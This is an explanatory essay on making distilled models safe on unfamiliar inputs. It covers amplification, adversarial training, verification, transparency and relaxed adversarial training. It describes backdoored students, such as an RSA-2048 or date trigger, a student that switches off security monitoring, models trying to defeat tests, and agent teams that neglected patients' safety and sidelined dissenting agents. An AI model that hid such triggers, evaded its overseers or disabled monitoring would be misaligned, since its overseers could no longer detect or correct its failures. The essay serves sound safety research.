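# Keeping a distilled model safe on inputs unlike its training data

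## Distillation, amplification and why average safety is not enough

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to copy another system, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, faster or cheaper to run. In the term's narrow sense, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible output. According to the legal research institute LawAI, developers now also use the term when they train a student on answers or reasoning written by the teacher, or have the teacher judge the student's attempts.

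The leading AI companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions for customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) lists one variant of distillation among the core techniques for refining a language model after its initial training. Companies also distil each other's models. LawAI reports that Elon Musk, testifying in the Musk v. Altman trial, acknowledged that his company xAI had done some distillation of OpenAI's models.

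A student model's mistakes usually do little harm, and its developers can correct them later. Safety researchers worry about cases where the teacher is slow and careful, the student is fast, and a single bad output could cause irreversible damage. Developers can compare the student with the teacher on only a limited set of inputs, but the student will also be used on inputs they never checked.

### How each student helps to build the next teacher

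Amplification, the reverse of distillation, makes a weaker system stronger but slower by giving a person or model more time, better tools, or many copies of a model to delegate to.

Suppose a software company wants to know why its payroll program sometimes loses a record. An engineer gives the question to forty copies of a language model working as agents, which can open files and run programs as well as write text. Some read the code, some try to reproduce the fault, others check what the first group reported, and the engineer settles disagreements. After six hours and about 1,000 calls to the model (a call is one request and one response), the team has an answer that neither the engineer nor a single copy would have reached alone. Few customers would wait six hours, so the company collects tens of thousands of such questions with the team's answers and trains one fast model, the student,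 to produce the same sort of answer in a minute. The team is both the student's teacher and an amplified overseer, since it knows enough to judge the student's work as well as to supply examples.

The company can now replace the forty old agents with forty copies of the new student. That makes a better team, whose answers can train a better student. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed this kind of repetition for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly: the training signal for a hard problem comes from combining solutions to easier ones. Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, sets out the loop in a few lines of pseudocode. With $H$ for the human and $A_n$ for the student after round $n$, it amounts to

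$$A_{n+1} = \text{Distill}(\text{Amplify}(H, A_n))$$

Cotra compares this with AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network proposed promising moves, and a slow search used them to look further ahead and find better ones. This search was the amplification step. In the distillation step, the network was trained to predict the search's choice without running it. But the search is a fixed algorithm that programmers understand well, whereas in Paul Christiano's scheme a person directs the amplification and decides how to split up the work.

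The loop is attractive because it might avoid a trade-off between ability and safety. A model that closely imitates a person stays within the range of known human behaviour, which limits both its ability and the harm it can do. A model trained to maximise some measure of success may find strategies that no person would think of, and some of those will score well but be disastrous. Christiano hopes to get ability from teamwork and keep the safety of imitation, because each student only has to copy a system that already behaves well.

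One of Cotra's conditions for success is that distillation must not introduce any misaligned optimisation, meaning any pursuit of aims that the teacher did not have. A student that breaks this condition does harm both when customers use it and when forty copies of it go into the next teacher. In a looser, present-day version of the loop, AI agents do research that feeds into a safety assessment of the next generation of agents. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that this research could produce a catastrophically misleading assessment even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage it.

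### Two demands on the student

Christiano requires the distillation step to produce a student that performs well on average over the tasks it receives and does nothing actively harmful on any input.

The second demand covers only malign failures, in which a model uses its ability towards a harmful end, and not benign ones, which are mere incompetence, so it is less extreme than it sounds. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adopts Christiano's notion of acceptable behaviour and counts both honest mistakes and failures to do anything interesting as acceptable. A student that replies "I don't know" to everything would meet the second demand but fail the first.

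Stating the demands exactly requires a catastrophe check, which is a rule or judge that takes an input $x$ and an output $y$ and returns $C(x,y)=1$ if the output is unacceptable and 0 otherwise. In the payroll case, the check might return 1 for any output that switches off the company's security monitoring. Let $D$ be the distribution of inputs used for training and testing, and $X$ the set of all inputs the student might receive. The first demand is that the average quality of the student's outputs is high over inputs drawn from $D$. The second is that $C(x,y)=0$ for every $x$ in $X$. Language models choose their outputs partly at random, so in practice a very small probability of $C(x,y)=1$ would be acceptable, provided it is that small on every input.

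The failure rate is the share of calls on which the check returns 1, and it depends on where the calls come from. The same student can have a failure rate of zero on its test questions and 5% on a particular customer's questions.

### What an average leaves out

Students already do well by the first standard. *MOPD* (2026) describes a method for merging several specialist teachers into one student. It reports that when the method was applied to MiMo-V2-Flash, a large production-scale model, the student matched or exceeded the corresponding teacher on most benchmarks. In smaller runs with teachers from outside the student's model line, however, training became unstable, and one run collapsed at around step 18. A benchmark score is also only an average over a list of tasks, and a student can learn a teacher's abilities without its restraint. Anthropic thinks models that rivals distil from Claude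 without permission are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards.

The training objective shows why rare failures slip through. In on-policy distillation, the variant that both *One Student, Many Teachers* and *MOPD* use, the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies the probability it would have given to each successive word. Training then reduces

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_T(y\mid x)}\right]$$

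where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_T$ the teacher, and the bracket is large whenever the student favours an answer that the teacher would hardly ever give. Both symbols $\mathbb{E}$ are averages. Suppose that on some prompt the student gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 tries, where the teacher would give it once in a trillion. That answer adds about $10^{-5}\times\ln(10^{7})$, or 0.00016, to the loss on that prompt. Harmless differences in wording add far more. The authors of *MOPD* report a gap of about 0.04 per token (a word or piece of a word) at the start of training with closely related teachers, and regard that as already low. Over an answer of 500 tokens it comes to about 20, which is more than 100,000 times what the harmful answer contributes. If the run samples only a few thousand answers to prompts of this kind, the harmful one will probably never come up at all.

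Inputs outside $D$ contribute nothing to the loss. An off-distribution input differs systematically from the training inputs, rather than just being new. Suppose the payroll team always worked on test copies of the software, where the only obstacles were broken scripts and stale files, and the student learned to remove whatever blocks its progress. On test copies, the student would act just as the team does using good sense. On a customer's live system, the obstacle may be the security monitoring. The team would have left the monitoring alone, but the training data contained no example of this.

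When a model's ordinary performance drops on new inputs, developers can collect those inputs and retrain it. Christiano accepts that this keeps the total shortfall limited over a long run, even as the inputs drift. Retraining does not work for a failure that removes the means of correction, because there may be no next round of training. Adding a safety term to the loss does not solve this problem either. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* points out that the resulting guarantee is still only an average, and that it no longer holds once deployment differs from training.

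*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues against counting on ability alone to close the gap between average and worst-case performance. Its main evidence is that game-playing systems such as AlphaZero, which are superhuman in ordinary play, remain highly vulnerable to opponents who search for their weaknesses. Go is a narrow domain and the evidence is a few years old, but it shows that a system can be superhuman on average and still perform badly in the worst case.

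### One failure in 100,000

Take a student that fails once in 100,000 calls. On a test of 1,000 questions it would get a clean record 99 times out of 100. Now put it into the payroll team, which makes 1,000 calls per answer. If failures strike independently, the chance that an answer contains at least one is

$$1-(1-10^{-5})^{1000}\approx 0.00995$$

or about 1%. A million answers from such teams take a billion calls, and a billion calls bring about 10,000 failures. The engineer may catch many of them, and a bad report that goes into the bin hurts nobody. But some calls do more than write reports, and one of the 10,000 may be the call that changes a live system.

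Repeating the loop can make failures much more common. Suppose a single failed call spoils an answer, nobody filters out the spoiled answers, and the next student reproduces them faithfully, so it fails on 1% of its calls. If a team then makes 1,000 calls to the new student for each answer, only about one answer in 22,000 will be free of failures. This model is pessimistic, but Christiano drew the same general lesson from it, that naive amplification destroys reliability and needs a companion procedure to restore it.

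He suggested a kind of vote in which three copies of the student discuss a decision, each propose an action, and then choose among the proposals. If failures are independent and two sound copies can always outvote a bad one, the failure rate drops from $10^{-5}$ to about $3\times10^{-10}$, and a billion decisions would produce 0.3 failures on average instead of 10,000. But the sound copies must recognise each other's proposals as good, which is harder for an open-ended plan than for an arithmetic problem.

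The more serious assumption is that the copies fail independently. A student that fails on one in 100,000 test inputs might have the same tiny chance of failing on any input, in which case voting among three copies makes failures much rarer. But it might instead fail every time on one unusual kind of input, which makes up a hundred-thousandth of the test set, and never on the rest. Voting doesn't help then, because all three copies receive the same input and fail together. If a customer sends mostly inputs of that kind, the failure rate for that customer is close to 100%.

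In the extreme case, the second student has a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is missing from the test set, the measured failure rate is zero, no matter how large the test is.

Even without triggers, a clean test record gives less assurance than one would like. Hubinger analyzes a simple statistical model in which every call, in training and in deployment, has the same unknown chance of failure, and all values of that chance are equally likely beforehand. After $n$ clean calls, the probability of at least one failure in the next $m$ is $m/(n+m+1)$. A developer who has run as many clean tests as there will be real calls therefore still faces about even odds of a failure. Reducing the probability to 1% takes roughly 99 clean tests for every real call, or 99 billion tests for a billion calls. The number of tests required is one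 reason to look for other ways of estimating the failure rate. ARC, the research group that Christiano founded, hopes to estimate from a model's inner workings how often it would cause a catastrophe, and then to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

### Adversarial training

Random testing waits for bad inputs to turn up. Adversarial training goes looking for them. An adversary, which may be a person, a program or the amplified overseer itself, searches for inputs on which the student fails. The trainers add those inputs to the training data with acceptable responses attached, and the adversary starts again on the corrected student. The standard formula comes from work on image recognition:

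$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{x'\in S(x)}\ell\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model, $y$ the correct answer, $\ell$ a measure of error, and $S(x)$ the set of altered versions of $x$ that the adversary may use, such as a photograph with changes too faint for a person to notice. The inner part finds the altered version that produces the largest error, and the outer part adjusts the model to keep that error low.

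For catastrophes the adversary needs more freedom than that, since the dangerous input may look nothing like any training example. Widening its choice to the whole of $X$, and using the catastrophe check in place of the error, gives an objective with one term for each of Christiano's demands:

$$\min_\theta\;\left\{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\ell(x;\theta)\big]+\lambda\,\max_{x\in X}\Pr\nolimits_\theta\big[C(x,y)=1\big]\right\}$$

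The number $\lambda$ sets how much average quality the trainers will give up for safety in the worst case.

Nobody knows how to compute that maximum for a large neural network. There are too many inputs to check them all, and a search that moves step by step towards worse behaviour can get stuck before it reaches the worst. The worst behaviour the adversary finds is therefore a lower bound on the true maximum, and the trainers are reducing that bound. It helps that the adversary only has to perform well on average. If a search misses an existing failure one time in ten, the trainers lose one test, which they can repeat.

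Repetition helps only if the adversary can produce the bad input, and a backdoor can make that very hard. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives the date as a simple trigger, since a date later than anything in the training data is a fair sign that training is over. An adversary can type a false date, but the trigger in Christiano's own example is much harder to produce. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody has published, and a student could behave perfectly until those primes appear in its input. The adversary would have to factor the number to find them, while the student only has to multiply two numbers and compare the result with RSA-2048.

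## Arguments about whether a student can be made safe on every input

An adversary that can't factor RSA-2048 will never trigger the backdoor, but someone who could read the student's internal workings might notice the multiplication and the comparison. Christiano's February 2018 argument for worst-case reliability depends on combining methods in this way, so that one can catch what another misses. He proposed to rule out only malign failures and to have an overseer much smarter than the student judge its outputs. He would then combine adversarial training with verification (proving that no input makes the student misbehave) and transparency (understanding its internal computation). He was hopeful but not confident that this would work. He thought that if systems built with today's methods turn out to be impossible to align, the difficulty of the worst case is one of the most likely reasons.

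### Which failures to rule out

A benign failure can still do damage, because on a strange input the student may behave erratically or do what an attacker wants. Christiano compares such failures to ordinary security holes and thinks removing them all is neither necessary nor possible. In a malign failure, by contrast, the errors all push in the same harmful direction.

The distinction between a mistake and a hostile aim can blur when a system predicts what its user wants and then searches every possible strategy for the one that best fits the prediction. If the prediction is slightly off, the search will favour strategies that exploit the error, and a small mistake does as much damage as a hostile aim would. Christiano hoped to keep the two kinds of failure separate by training for corrigibility, a disposition to help people notice and correct the system's mistakes, instead of training for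 the best possible action. He called that hope highly speculative.

The catastrophe check can also be impossible to pass if it depends only on what happens after the student acts. In *Alignment Newsletter #43*, which summarises and criticises Christiano's essays, the safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019) considers such a check in a world that could contain anything. In some such worlds, disaster comes whatever the student does. For example, the payroll server might burn down whether the student types a command or does nothing. There is then an input $x$ with $C(x,y)=1$ for every $y$, and no student can pass. Developers must either limit which worlds count or make the check depend on whether the student could have known that its output would cause harm. Shah remarks that the second kind of check sounds very much like a test of corrigibility. He also suspects that even a fairly weak corrigible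 model would know enough to avoid catastrophes, in which case corrigibility is the only property that must never fail.

### Searching for failures

Christiano illustrates the problem with adversarial training by imagining an adversary that needs $2^N$ seconds to find the $N$th failure. In a year it finds 24. A thousand times as much computing power raises the total only to 34, because each doubling of computing power adds one failure. If a million deployed copies then ran into failures at the same pace, they would reach the 44th within a year, and the developers would have fixed only the first 34. Real failures won't follow such a neat formula, but the argument depends only on deployment being a much larger search for failures than any training run.

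His answer was to make the adversary's job easier. The adversary could itself be an amplified system, use evidence from inside the student, alter the student's internal computation, or describe a situation that it cannot construct (a pseudo-input). *AI Alignment 2018-2019 Review* also argues that the adversary should be more capable than the model it is training, and that amplification is one way to get such an adversary.

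Shah grants that an adversary with enough extra information might find every failure that matters, but he objects that nobody would know it had. If a search finds no failures, developers can't tell whether none remain or the adversary isn't good enough to find them. Christiano's replies dealt with verification and transparency but did not address this objection, which still stands.

### Proving that no failure exists

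A proof would settle the matter that a search leaves open. The most direct proof is a list of every possible input with a check beside each one, which is far too long to write. Verification methods shorten it by giving the adversary more freedom than it would really have. Let $g(x)$ measure how badly the student behaves on input $x$, and let $Z$ be a larger set that contains all the real inputs along with some impossible ones. Then

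$$\max_{x\in X} g(x)\;\le\;\max_{z\in Z}\tilde g(z)$$

where $\tilde g$ extends the measure to the impossible inputs. If the right-hand side is below the danger level, so is the left, and a well-chosen $Z$ makes the right-hand side much easier to compute.

A toy example shows both the benefit and the drawback. Suppose a network takes a number $a$ between 0 and 1 and computes $a-a$, which is always 0. If the adversary can choose the two copies of $a$ separately, which no real input could do, the largest possible output is $1-0=1$. This bound proves the network safe for every value of $a$ if only outputs above 2 are dangerous. If outputs above 0.5 are dangerous, the attempted proof fails, even though the network is still safe.

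In a large network these false alarms accumulate, and Christiano admits that proving anything about an interesting model is extremely hard. He sees some hope because developers can train the student to be easy to verify and can choose a property that it satisfies by a wide margin. The other obstacle is knowing what to prove. At first sight this looked to him like a deal-breaker, because nobody can write down a formula for "does nothing catastrophic".

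One of his suggestions is to use the overseer as the specification. Developers would train a slow, reliable model of the overseer and prove that the fast student never does anything the slow model would reject. They could repeat this at each round of amplification, building each trusted model from the one before. The first model in the chain would still need a separate guarantee, which might come from its being weak or handling only a narrow range of questions.

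Another suggestion needs no written specification. It extends the catastrophe check to the adversary's impossible inputs, then tests whether an adversary with that extra freedom can find a failure. Shah could not tell what specific method Christiano had in mind. ARC's later project to estimate a model's catastrophe rate is related to this idea. The estimator has to be adversarially robust because the developers will train the model to lower the estimate. ARC says this plan depends on several ingredients working as hoped.

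Shah objected that most verification methods assume unlimited, fast access to the specification, whereas an amplified overseer is slow and takes a lot of computation to consult. Christiano replied that if the specification takes somewhat more computation than the student, verification should also take only somewhat more. The size of the increase depends on the amplification, and the payroll team makes 1,000 calls for every answer. Shah then suggested that a worst-case guarantee would take orders of magnitude more consultations than training does, and that the ratio would get worse in complicated environments. Christiano doubted that this holds for easy properties. For example, an untrained network never disables security monitoring, because it never does anything coherent, and keeping that property may add little to the computation needed to learn a hard job. Shah agreed that he had not found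 a clear obstruction, which leaves his objection as a worry about how much computation verification would take rather than a reason to think it impossible. He also pointed out that developers have to extend the overseer's judgements to all possible inputs after consulting it on only a few, and the replies do not remove that difficulty.

The most concrete results in this line of work are in image recognition. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that, as of early 2023, a leading method called DensePure could certify its answers on 77.8% of photographs from a standard collection against very faint changes by an attacker. For changes three times as large, still too faint for a person to see, the figure fell to 54.6%. The best classifier without a guarantee labelled 91% of unaltered photographs correctly. Each certificate covers only faint alterations of one photograph,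 so it does not extend to off-distribution inputs, which by definition are not faint alterations of familiar ones.

Theorems presented in January 2026 give guarantees for corrigibility itself, over many steps and when the agent has incomplete information about its surroundings. They bound the chance of failure in terms of the agent's learning and planning errors, but developers don't know how large those errors are for a distilled student on unfamiliar inputs. Neither line of work proves anything about a trained language model.

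### Looking for the machinery of a failure

Christiano's most original argument is about transparency. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, improves only what training exercises, so a part of the student that never or hardly ever runs in training does not become capable of anything. But a malign failure takes skill. To switch off the security monitoring without raising an alarm, the student must predict how the system will respond and plan several steps ahead. It must therefore use machinery that also ran in training, where conditions led that machinery to produce good behaviour, and in some sense the student must have been testing for those conditions all along. If so, inspectors can study the student's computation on ordinary training data instead of trying to understand everything it could ever do.

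Shah took this to assume that the student would generalise poorly outside its training data, and he was not confident that it would. Christiano replied that he was not assuming this. He argued that the student may behave very intelligently on new inputs, but the parts responsible must have done something useful in training, because nothing else could have made them intelligent. Shah accepted this answer, which resolves his objection.

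The argument works well for the RSA-2048 backdoor, where the student contains a comparison with no legitimate purpose, which an inspector might find without knowing the primes. It works less well for the student that learned to remove whatever blocks its progress, because that student did not check for any special condition in training. The same rule deletes a stale file on a test copy and turns off the monitoring on a live system, so the inspector would have to notice that an exception is missing. Christiano warned that the whole discussion was subtle and easy to get wrong.

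He also saw a danger in the natural response to a failure the inspectors find, which is to generate examples of it and train it away. After many rounds, the developers may be left with only the failures they can't understand. Unless they have great faith in their tools, he thought, they should treat one visible catastrophic failure as a near-miss and seriously rework the project. Shah concluded more generally that transparency adds safety without guaranteeing it, because nobody can show that the tools reveal every failure in a form people understand. Researchers have since tested such tools by planting failures in models and asking auditors to find them. These tests measure how often the tools work, but they can't show that the tools reveal every failure.

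### Voting among copies

Christiano had proposed his vote among three copies of a student in 2016, under the name reliability amplification. Suppose each copy fails 1% of the time, independently. At least two of the three fail together with probability

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99)+(0.01)^3\approx 0.0003$$

or 0.03%, an improvement of about 34 times. Exactly one copy is bad in 2.9% of votes, and the two sound ones may not always outvote it. If the bad proposal wins a tenth of those, the failure rate is 0.32%, and if the copies can do no better than pick a proposal at random, it goes back to 1%.

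Christiano gives an example with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks one of the hundred at random. If the copies with good answers can't recognise each other's answers as good, no vote will bring the failure rate below 1%. Long tasks are harder still, because each copy may have its own plan. Once the group takes one copy's first step, it has to rely on that copy, since no other knows how to continue. The copies would have to agree on a plan that any of them could continue. They also need roughly equal abilities, since a much cleverer bad copy could persuade the others.

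Voting costs ability too, as copies that spend their time arguing have less time for the task. Let one round of amplification raise ability by $\Delta'$ and multiply the failure rate by $R'$, and let one round of voting lower ability by $\Delta$ and divide the failure rate by $R$. Undoing the damage of one amplification takes $\log R'/\log R$ rounds of voting, so the loop comes out ahead only if

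$$\frac{\Delta'}{\log R'}>\frac{\Delta}{\log R}$$

If a team of 1,000 calls multiplies failures by 1,000 and each round of voting cuts them by a factor of 34, two rounds are needed to offset the increase. Christiano thought it plausible, but far from certain, that the inequality would hold.

All of this concerns lapses that occur at random. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines that one day in a million he feels an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. In a large group of such people, more than one would rarely feel the urge on the same day. He distinguishes this from failures that a particular situation triggers in every copy at once, a separate problem he calls security amplification.

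Even a modest overlap in failures makes the vote much less reliable. Suppose the copies fail 1% of the time as before, but a tenth of those failures come from a blind spot they share. The vote now fails about 0.12% of the time, four times as often as it would if the failures were fully independent. Adding more voters cannot push the rate below the 0.1% that the blind spot contributes. Engineers who had separate teams write the same safety-critical program learned decades ago that they could not trust the programs to fail independently. Copies of one student share all their weights, so there is even less reason to expect their failures to be independent.

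### Whether amplification gives a safe overseer

Much of Christiano's case rests on an overseer that is both smarter than the student and safe. The two properties need separate evidence.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* considers overseers that have weaknesses of their own. Rewarding a student for pleasing such an overseer can teach it to exploit those weaknesses. Imitation is less risky because it doesn't reward the student for fooling the overseer. FAR.AI rates the imitation-based form of Christiano's loop as medium risk and training on a learned reward as high risk. The hazard that remains with imitation comes from delegation. If one copy in the team produces an answer that misleads the copy reading it, the error can spread through the whole tree of questions.

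In FAR.AI's experiment with Go, amplification reduced a program's weakness to adversarial attack without removing it. The researchers trained an opponent against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, using less than 14% of the computing power that went into KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo relies on a slow search, which is the amplification step in Cotra's comparison. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attack still worked when the search made 10 million visits to possible positions, far more than superhuman play requires. In 2023 the researchers gave personal estimates of a 20% chance that anyone would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms the world, and a 35% chance that nobody ever would.

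An attacker searched for the weakness in Go, but recent work found problems in teams of language models without an attacker. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 business tasks to single agents and to cooperating teams built from the same model. In results for Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. Another model scored the ethics of each proposal from 1 to 7 on the ten consulting tasks, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Part of this gap came from single agents refusing the job, but it was still 2.27 points with refusals removed.

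When some agents on these teams declined to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on, and the final proposal reflected the views of those who remained. This matters for any scheme that relies on sound copies to restrain bad ones. The teams had no rule like Christiano's vote, which gives a dissenting copy a fixed share of the decision.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which the instructions described as fatal if missed. Treating a patient cost \$4,000 and discharging one cost \$500. The agents were supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while spending no more than \$1,000 per patient. This was impossible because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95%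 target, and discharging everyone else costs an average of \$1,445 per patient. Every program therefore had to fall short of the safety target or go over budget.

A team of one manager and eight programmers gave up far more safety than a single agent. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the share of sepsis cases caught fell by about 59 percentage points. It fell by 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, and only 1 and 5 with the two less capable models. The gap doesn't always grow with ability, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all on another task. Still, a developer can't infer how safe a team will be from how safe a single agent is.

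Srinivasan and colleagues identify diffusion of responsibility as the main cause. Each programmer looked after one module, so often nobody ran the complete program on real data, and agents who did see the harm tended to treat it as outside their assignment. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Combining a written safety specification with one agent who was responsible for the whole system and could change any part of it worked across all the models.

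These teams were building products rather than judging a student, and their task forced them into a bad choice. But amplification produced them, and a student that faithfully copied such a team would also copy its neglect of patients. Christiano's assumption that safe parts make a safe overseer fails by default in these experiments. The sepsis result suggests that organising the team well can make the assumption hold, at least where developers know which harm to put in the specification.

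The loop has another gap, because the overseer must catch any harmful aim that distillation introduces, but its own guarantee covers only average performance, so it might miss an obscure aim. Christiano replies that checking the current student is one of the tasks the system trains on, so good average performance should include doing most of the checks well. This training makes the overseer more likely to catch the problems it practises on, but it will still get some checks wrong, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

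### Whether every input matters

Two writers think Christiano's standard is stricter than safety requires. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, defines a dangerous input as one that gives the model a real chance to act against its developers and succeed. He calls the central problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can train and test only on safe inputs, and the model must then behave well on dangerous ones the first time, because developers get no second try after a catastrophic failure.

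Carlsmith requires good behaviour only on the dangerous inputs that the model will in fact meet. He is confident that his friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, though Bob has never had the chance and nobody has proved how Bob would act in every conceivable situation. By this standard, the RSA-2048 backdoor is harmless as long as nobody factors the number, whereas under Christiano's standard it is a failure from the start.

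The relaxation helps less than it seems to, because developers have to know which inputs are coming. A student that answers a billion calls will meet situations nobody planned for, and some people will choose their inputs carefully. Carlsmith himself lists several obstacles. People may be unable to tell good behaviour from bad even on safe inputs, or to produce good behaviour once they can recognise it. They can't obtain some inputs at all, such as those from a world in which someone has factored RSA-2048. The model may be trying to defeat the tests, and its internals are hard to read. In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, he adds that a model's motivations could generalise badly to new situations even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

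Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, rejects the premise more directly. He calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural" in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. A grader here is anything that scores a system's plans, including an overseer. A child who wants his mother to judge that he is working hard will look for ways to fool her, so her judgement has to be right about every plan he could think of. A child who wants to work hard has no reason to fool her or himself, and he will still do his homework even if his motives are patchy and inexact.

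Turner also applies this to bad behaviour in rare situations. A man might be kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes violent towards his wife. If he knows this and isn't already there, he will stay away from the house and try to fix the problem. A reflective AI with decent values might likewise avoid the inputs that bring out its worst behaviour.

That reply works only if the man knows about the house and is free to stay away. A distilled student typically has neither advantage, because customers choose its inputs and ordinary distillation doesn't teach it where it fails. Turner's warning about graders applies more strongly to the training itself. If developers penalise the student whenever the catastrophe check returns 1, they reward both safe outputs and unsafe outputs that the check misses. Training the student to copy a careful teacher reduces this problem, but it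 gives the student no examples for situations the teacher never encountered.

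## Relaxed adversarial training: describing failures that cannot be staged

Developers can show the teacher more situations, but they can't produce some situations at all. No tester can type the two prime factors of RSA-2048, and nobody can write everything a payroll agent will see on a customer's system five years from now, because the software, logs and emails don't exist yet.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes a large family of cases that includes RSA-2048. In each, the student looks for a property of its input that is much easier to check for than to produce an example of. Sometimes nobody knows whether an input with that property exists. Hubinger's 2019 example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that nobody had proved at the time. The adversary could not have shown that such a proof exists, whereas it can show that a triggering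 input exists for RSA-2048, because the number is known not to be prime.

### Pseudo-inputs and acceptability

To avoid this problem, Christiano proposes letting the adversary describe a dangerous input instead of producing it. The description, called a pseudo-input, represents every input that fits it. An example is "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The overseer judges how the student would behave on such inputs, and training penalises the student if the overseer expects it to behave badly, even though nobody has run the student on one.

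Christiano set two conditions. It must still be easy enough for a student to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and it must be easy for the adversary to find a pseudo-input on which the student behaves unacceptably, if one exists. Allowing more descriptions makes the second condition easier to meet and the first harder. At the extreme, the adversary could offer "inputs that would make the student want to kill everyone". Every student fails on that description by definition, even a safe one that would never meet such an input, so his version has to exclude descriptions of this kind.

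Hubinger also sets two conditions for acceptability. Developers should be satisfied with any model that always behaves acceptably and scores well on average, and requiring acceptable behaviour shouldn't make an already hard task much harder. A ban on one particular file-deletion command is easy to obey but fails the first condition, because it leaves too many other ways to do harm. Banning anything a customer might later regret would prevent much of the harm but fails the second, because it would also rule out most useful work. Hubinger suggests corrigibility, honesty towards the overseer, and myopia (roughly, concern only for the immediate task) as properties that might meet both conditions, without settling on one.

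### From a description to a penalty

Let $M$ be the student and $\text{Amp}(M)$ an overseer built from it, such as the engineer with forty copies of it. A pseudo-input $\alpha$ is a test that any input $x$ either passes or fails. The check $C$ now takes the student as an argument, and $C(M,x)$ means that $M$ behaves unacceptably on $x$.

In the simplest version, the overseer answers two questions. On which pseudo-input is $M$ especially likely to do something unacceptable? And is $M$ in fact unacceptable on that pseudo-input? Writing $\text{Adv}(M)$ for the answer to the first question, the penalty is

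$$\mathcal{L}_M=C\big(M,\text{Adv}(M)\big)$$

which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Hubinger was not satisfied with this. It treats a failure that could happen tomorrow like one that will almost certainly never happen, and it relies on somebody ruling out the unfair descriptions in advance.

His preferred version uses probabilities. The overseer proposes a pseudo-input $\alpha=\text{Adv}(M)$. It then estimates how likely an input met in deployment is to fit $\alpha$, and how likely the student is to behave unacceptably on an input that does. The penalty is the product:

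$$\mathcal{L}_M=P_M\big(\alpha(x)\mid x\sim\text{deploy}\big)\cdot P_M\big(C(M,x)\mid\alpha(x),\,x\sim\text{deploy}\big)$$

Here $P_M(A\mid B)$ is the probability that the overseer reports for $A$ given $B$. The unfair description now does little harm, because a good overseer assigns a near-zero probability to a safe student meeting an input that fits it.

The product stands in for the quantity developers care about, the student's overall chance of failure in deployment:

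$$P\big(C(M,x)\mid x\sim\text{deploy}\big)\approx\max_{\alpha}\;P\big(\alpha(x)\mid x\sim\text{deploy}\big)\cdot P\big(C(M,x)\mid\alpha(x),\,x\sim\text{deploy}\big)$$

The right-hand side can't exceed the left, since it counts only failures that fit one description. Suppose a student has two unrelated faults. One affects one input in a million and causes a failure 90% of the time, and the other affects one in ten million and causes a failure half the time. The true failure rate is 0.95 per million. If the adversary finds the first fault, the estimate is close, at 0.9 per million. If it finds only the second, the estimate is 0.05 per million, and the true rate is 19 times that.

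Hubinger wrote that the two sides are equal only when a description matches the failures exactly. A commenter pointed out that a description fitting every input also makes them equal, because the first factor is then 1 and the second is the overall failure rate. But then the overseer has to estimate the failure rate without the adversary's help. Hubinger keeps the adversary because developers can restrict it to descriptions that are easy to check, and can train it separately by rewarding it for descriptions that raise the estimated chance of failure.

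### The RSA-2048 student

An ordinary adversary would miss a student that misbehaves only when its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, because it can't factor the number to construct that input. A relaxed adversary that can read the student's internals finds the multiplication and the comparison, and proposes "an input containing two large numbers whose product is RSA-2048".

Suppose the overseer gives a 10% chance that the factors are public while the student is in use, and expects one call in a million to contain them if they are. It is 99% sure that the student would misbehave on such a call. The penalty is $0.1\times10^{-6}\times0.99$, or about one in ten million, which amounts to an average of 99 failures over a billion calls. A penalty this small could easily have little effect next to the other terms of the training loss. In a footnote, Hubinger suggests a variant that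 uses the chance of a fitting input turning up at any point in deployment. With a billion calls, that chance is about 10%, and so is the penalty.

Either way, the training signal no longer depends on anyone factoring the number. The overseer has no examples of inputs that fit the description, so it must work out the student's behaviour from its mechanism. Hubinger thinks this may be feasible because the overseer has to predict only whether the student would fail, and only properties that the student can test for should affect that. An overseer that knows everything the student knows ought to know which properties those are.

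I suspect the weak point is "ought to know," because a student can carry out a comparison spread over thousands of weights even if no copy of it can report doing so. Deciding whether two programs compute the same thing also takes an enormous amount of computation in general, so even a very capable overseer could miss a well-scrambled comparison.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

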